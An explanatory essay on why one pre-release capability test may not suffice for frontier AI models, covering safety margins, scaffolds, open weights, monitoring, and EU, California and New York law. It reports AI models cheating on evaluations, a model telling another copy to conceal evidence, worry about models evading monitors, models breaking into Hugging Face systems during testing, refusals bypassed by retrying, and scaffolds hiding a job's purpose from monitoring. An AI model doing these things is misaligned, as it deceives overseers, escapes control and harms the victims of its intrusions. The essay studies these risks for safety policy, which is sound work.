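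To estimate a worst case for April 2026, METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave an estimate of the model's time horizon and of how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing. METR then projected the growth forward, starting 60 days before the test because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in internal use. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections as its worst case, which was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes.

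Other reasonable methods mostly gave upper bounds below 20 hours, and METR judged that even 20 hours was too short for either danger. It reasoned that a model at that level would still fail at least half of the tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game using only what can be learned from playing it. Twenty hours is about seven times as long as 2 hours 42 minutes.

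That margin had to cover six months of new models. If new models usually bring larger gains than better scaffolds bring to old ones, the margin should also have covered six months of better scaffolds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The report explicitly assumes no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute. It also excludes misuse, including help with weapons, and most kinds of sabotage inside the developer. It relies on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify, including an assurance that the company had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

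METR's forecast gave a number and a period, so others can compare it with what happened. In June 2026, shortly after the six months ended, METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours on a newer version of its task suite. This is below the forecast's worst case for April, so the forecast held under METR's standard scoring. However, the model cheated too often for the estimate to be reliable.

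Few company assessments are this specific, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped numerical triggers or buffers from their policies. A wide margin is also possible only for a model far below the threshold. At the other extreme, Thesis9 reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" in hacking, the top level in its framework, so premises 3 and 4 no longer matter for that danger.

Even a good safety margin expires at the end of its stated period. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then renew the assessment.

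### Replacement by a stronger model

Renewing an assessment seems less pressing if the model will soon be obsolete. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or roughly a sixfold increase in a year, and the leading models of that spring exceeded even the faster trend.

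By the time outsiders have learned how to raise a model's scores by the last few points, many of its users will have moved to a successor, which the developer will have assessed with newer scaffolds and harder tests. Together with the earlier objections, this is a good reason to think that one assessment may well be enough when a capable developer tests a closed model thoroughly, finds it far below a threshold and retires it within about a year.

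But assessing the successor does not strengthen the safeguards on the older model. If the older model stays on sale and someone makes it as capable as its successor, they will face only the safeguards the developer chose for a weaker model. The developer can prevent this by withdrawing the older model or giving it the successor's safeguards.

Frequent releases also make retesting less likely, because they leave evaluators less time to go back to older models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from fast development and soaring compute costs.

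### Weights that stay in circulation

Premise 5 is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The safeguards that remain are often weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals just by retrying a few times.

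The same property is one of the benefits of open weights. A hospital or research group can build on a model knowing that its provider can't change or discontinue it.

Low prices make it easier to experiment with open-weight models. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, a user could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model, which is weaker, and try different prompts and scaffolds. AISI did not specifically try to elicit the open-weight models' capabilities, and said that it had probably slightly underestimated them.

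An assessment made at release is more likely to become outdated the longer people use the model. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that somebody finds an enhancement that takes a particular model across a threshold. The total chance is 3% if the developer retires the model after one year, but about 26% if people keep using the weights for ten years. The real annual chance is unknown and would not stay constant. It might fall as people lose interest in the model, or rise as stronger models produce better training data for it.

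New models often replace open-weight ones too, so old weights usually add little to the danger from new ones. An attacker who can download GLM-5.2, for example, has little reason to spend months improving a model from 2024. But this holds only while developers keep publishing stronger weights. If they decide that their next models are too dangerous to publish, the last published ones will remain the best that anyone can download, and outsiders will have good reason to work on them for years.

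It also offers little reassurance when the replacements are approaching dangerous levels. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

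### What can supplement a test at release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR rejected sole reliance on testing before release. It called such testing probably necessary but "insufficient to ensure safety on its own". Its reasons had little to do with scaffolds and concerned dangers that arise before release. Someone could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue harmful goals while the developer was using it internally. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms. In July 2026, Axios reported an example in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face by themselves during safety testing.

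METR recommended earlier tests, capability forecasts, better security, internal monitoring and more disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds a more general reason not to rely on pre-deployment testing: it cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. Retesting, monitoring, staged release and withdrawal are further measures that deal with what happens after release.

Retesting can find abilities that the first evaluators missed and abilities that outsiders have added since, provided the new test uses current scaffolds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the period after deployment among the times when company policies may specify testing. METR has also started to date its broader assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February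 16 and March 16, and METR ran a second exercise from August to October. These exercises concern internal use rather than old models on public sale, but their dates show when the evidence was current.

Testing on a fixed schedule misses changes that happen between tests. Developers can respond faster if certain events trigger a new test, such as a new version of the model, a new fine-tuning service or a published scaffold that greatly raises a score. New versions matter even if the name stays the same. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts. Triggers fail when the event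 is private. A criminal group that builds a much better scaffold won't publish it, so the developer will have no reason to run a new test.

Monitoring can catch some of these private improvements. A developer that serves a model through its own interface can look for suspicious requests and block the accounts behind them, and it can find people misusing the model in ways that no evaluator thought of. However, the developer may notice only after the harm has started, and a scaffold can hide a job's purpose by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests or spreading the requests across several providers. Monitoring also can't reveal an ability that nobody has tried to use.

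In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that OpenAI's internal monitoring had found incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, but worried that further training could produce models that misbehave just as much and are better at evading the monitors. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't settle whether this has happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

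**Staged release** limits the first users to a small group so that the developer can learn from them before widening access. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, the company launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help. Its Daybreak programme offers a version that refuses less, but only to approved security users, whom OpenAI still monitors.

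Skilled early users may find enhancements that an evaluator missed in a few weeks of testing. But users vetted by a company are mostly defenders, who may not look for the same things as attackers, and some techniques will appear only years later. If the last stage is to publish the weights, the earlier stages amount to a longer test before an irreversible release.

**Withdrawal** lets a developer act on problems that the other three measures detect. Taking a closed model off sale stops outsiders from using it through the developer's interface, and a developer willing to disrupt customers who depend on the model can do this quickly. METR points out that the risk of theft remains, because the developer still has the weights.

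People can still retest a model after its weights are public, but a bad result can then serve only as a warning, for example to organisations that need to fix their software before attackers learn to use the model as well as the evaluators did.

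## What the law requires after release

Developers have mostly decided for themselves when to retest a model after release. The European Union, California and New York have now passed laws that limit that discretion. All three use training compute to identify the most powerful models, but they differ on what a developer must do when somebody else makes its model more capable.

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It tests the model, finds it below the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and releases it in March in all three places. In October another firm, with only an ordinary paid account, publishes a scaffold that raises the model above the threshold without changing its weights.

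### The European duty to keep assessing

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and first offers it in the EU. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks continuously, from the first large training run and for as long as the model is on the market and in use, so a single assessment before release is not enough.

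These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A July 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems. The enforcement powers over general-purpose models still took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned, the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

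The Act has little detail on how to assess a model. Most of the guidance is in the Safety and Security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others must show this in some other way and may face more requests for information.

Signatories must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, which is close to Redwood's idea of a bounding adversary. Their tests must also match the scaffolds and tools they expect people to use with the model, including any they know are already used with similar models. If the October scaffold resembles one that was popular in March, the developer should have tested something like it before release. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days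 appropriate for most such tests, whereas METR had about two weeks with o1-preview and its early version.

The developer must leave a safety margin for scaffolds that nobody could have foreseen. The margin must account for improvements in capability after the assessment and the chance that the evaluators missed something, but the Code gives no number or unit for it.

The developer then gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A developer could write, for example, that its explanation no longer holds if any public scaffold doubles the model's score on a named hacking test. Outsiders could check a condition like that, but the Code does not require developers to be so specific.

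After release, signatories monitor the model until they take it off the market. Suggested methods include rewards for reporting faults, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories and online forums for new patterns of use. Signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed. These evaluators may find a better scaffold before an attacker does.

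A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. The examples in the Code include:

- a condition that the developer listed in advance has come true
- the model's capabilities have changed, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute
- people have built the model into other systems in a materially different way
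- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the old assessment is materially inaccurate

A developer must also update the report at least every six months for a model that is among its most capable on the market, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed. This deadline doesn't apply to models that are no longer among the developer's most capable, even if the developer still sells them.

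The October scaffold fits several of the listed grounds. Once the developer learns of the scaffold, it must redo the parts of its assessment that no longer hold and update the report. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. But if the original margin was wide enough to cover the scaffold, the case for release is still valid and the developer may not need to do anything.

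The deadline is the vaguest part of this duty. A developer that changes its own model must finish the new assessment before the changed version goes on sale, but if the change comes from outside, the developer only has to finish "within a reasonable amount of time". If the scaffold's makers keep it private, the developer may never learn that it has a duty to act.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

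Different rules apply to the firm that built the scaffold. Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission decided that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

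A third of the example model's training compute is 10^26 operations. Building the scaffold used no training compute, so under this test the firm does not become a provider of the model, no matter how much more dangerous the scaffold makes it.

The firm may still be the provider of an AI system if it sells a product that combines its scaffold with the model. Its duties then depend mainly on what the product is for. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date of the duties for uses that the Act lists as high-risk from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the model's developer instead put the scaffold into its own product, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the product, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

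Most fine-tuning would also fall below the one-third threshold, since even the most compute-intensive case in the survey by Davidson and colleagues used about 10% of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the threshold, which it called forward-looking.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the test's limit for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For the model in the example, that is only about 1% of the original compute. Whether a firm becomes a provider could therefore depend on whether the developer published the model's training compute.

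Anyone whose modification of a model with systemic risk exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, though some of the paperwork covers only the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the Commission would decide case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

The Commission set the limit high partly because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effect of such a large modification. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This division of responsibility is sensible for a closed model, because its developer can still change the safeguards or cut off access, but it works much less well for open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk has the same duty to assess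 it but cannot recall downloaded copies, and the people who fine-tune those copies usually have no duty as model providers.

This reading is not final, because the guidelines do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The one-third figure is "indicative", so a lawyer could argue that a modification using less compute than that has still significantly changed a model's capabilities if it takes the model over a danger threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* weakens this argument, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they exceed one third.

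### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

*California SB 53* (2025), as published in AGORA, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define a substantial modification, but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a change qualifies.

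The October scaffold would not trigger a new report, because the developer has neither modified the model nor deployed a new version. The legislators did expect outsiders to add software, since their definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for combination with other software. But the duty to report arises when the developer deploys the model, not when someone combines it with other software.

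If the developer itself released the same scaffold, the answer would be less clear. The law defines a frontier model by its training, which suggests that a new scaffold around unchanged weights is not a new version. A developer could still include major scaffold changes in its own definition of a substantial modification, and it would then have to follow that definition.

Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so a company's promises about old models can become legal duties. The state can enforce a promise to review every public model every six months, but a promise to reassess "as needed" is much harder to enforce. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

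Some other duties might apply after October. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it might break the law if it kept telling the public that the model lacks an ability the scaffold has demonstrated. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. If the developer's own staff adopted the scaffold, a later summary might have to cover it.

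The duty to report safety incidents would not apply to the discovery itself. A "critical safety incident" must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Harm from a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person closely directed through the scaffold would probably not qualify.

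Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model and sets the trigger for a transparency report almost exactly as California's law does, so the scaffold would not trigger a new report in New York either.

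A firm that only builds applications on other companies' models would have no duties under New York's new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that such firms are not frontier developers. The same is true in California, which has a matching definition. A firm that fine-tuned published weights would probably be exempt in both states too, unless it used more than 10^26 operations itself.

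The table compares what the original developer would have to do after different events, assuming it has signed the EU's Code and its state framework contains no extra commitments.

| Event after release | European Union | California, and New York from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer releases a retrained version | New assessment before the version goes on sale, if the change undermines the old one | New transparency report, if the modification is substantial |
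| An outside firm publishes a much better scaffold | Updated assessment within a reasonable time, if the scaffold undermines the old one | No new report |
| An outside firm fine-tunes the weights with 1% of the original compute | Same as for the scaffold | No new report |
| Six months pass | Updated report for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions | No new report; the developer reviews its framework yearly |
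| A serious incident occurs | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

An earlier New York State Senate draft came closer to dealing with later enhancements. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether people could modify the model, run it with more computing resources or combine it with other software in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to review their safety protocols every year in light of changes in their models' capabilities. The final law keeps a yearly review of the framework but drops the list of enhancements that testing had to consider.

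New York may still add requirements. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that the office may consider further reporting or publication duties. For example, it could require a new report when a developer learns of a large gain in an old model's capabilities, if a court agreed that the statute allows this.

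The penalties are small for companies of this size. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) lists a maximum of $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. New York's legislature first wanted $10 million and $30 million. President Trump issued an executive order against such state laws in December 2025, and Skadden warned that the federal government might challenge New York's law.

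### The fine-tuning rule in SB 1047

In 2024, California nearly adopted a broader law, SB 1047, which would have regulated some fine-tuned models as well as the originals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the committee analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, the bill would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, or if somebody made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

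That fixed limit would have covered more fine-tuning of the largest models than the Commission's one-third test does, because a fixed amount of compute is a smaller share of the original training compute for a larger model. For the model in the example, SB 1047 would have applied to fine-tuning that used at least 10% of the original compute, compared with 33% under the EU test. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, the SB 1047 threshold would fall to 1%, while the EU threshold would stay at 33%.

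Neither limit covers a scaffold. An early draft of SB 1047 dealt with scaffolds more indirectly. It required the developer to determine, before training began, whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that this determination had to allow for a safety margin and for "posttraining modifications". The developer would have had to consider something like the October scaffold in advance, but it would have had to forecast the effect without a model to test.

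### What a compute trigger can and cannot do

These laws use training compute to determine which models are powerful enough to regulate. The EU also uses it to determine when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible. Training compute works poorly for this second purpose because many of the enhancements that outsiders can afford use almost none.

The Commission's counting rules also leave out other sources of capability. When a provider uses a larger model's answers to train a smaller one, it doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. Nor does it have to count the compute for auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score outputs. A verifier that chooses among answers would probably fall under the same exception, even though verifiers can bring large gains. Users' inference compute doesn't count either, so the smaller model in Ord's example would stay below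 all three laws' thresholds for the most powerful models.

Yet there are good reasons to keep compute as the first filter. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for capability but values it because providers can express it as one number and estimate it fairly easily, with a permitted error of 30%. Companies plan their compute before a large training run, so they can know early that the law will apply to them. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute still explains most of the performance differences among frontier models.

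A trigger based on measured capability could still miss capable models, because someone would have to elicit a model's abilities well enough to discover that the law applied. A developer that tested half-heartedly might escape regulation. Under a compute threshold, scaffold authors don't have to test for weapons and hacking abilities. If they all had to measure capability instead, thousands of small firms would need to run these tests, which even specialist evaluators find difficult.

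The EU compensates in two ways for the fact that training compute is an imperfect proxy. First, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Second, once a model is covered, the Code's triggers for reassessing it have little to do with training compute. California and New York have copied the compute threshold but have not added comparable triggers for models already on sale. The EU's approach therefore deals best of the three with enhancements that take little compute, though much depends on how strictly the AI Office applies words such as "material" and "reasonable".

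### Proposals for models already on sale

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can easily tell early on if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria favour a compute threshold, but they would also allow a simple extra trigger, such as a fixed date for retesting every model that a large developer still sells.

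In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers. For a released model, the value of such a law would depend on how often developers had to repeat the assessments and whether outside testers could retest old models with new scaffolds. If the duties applied only to new models, still no one would have to retest the March model after the October scaffold came out.
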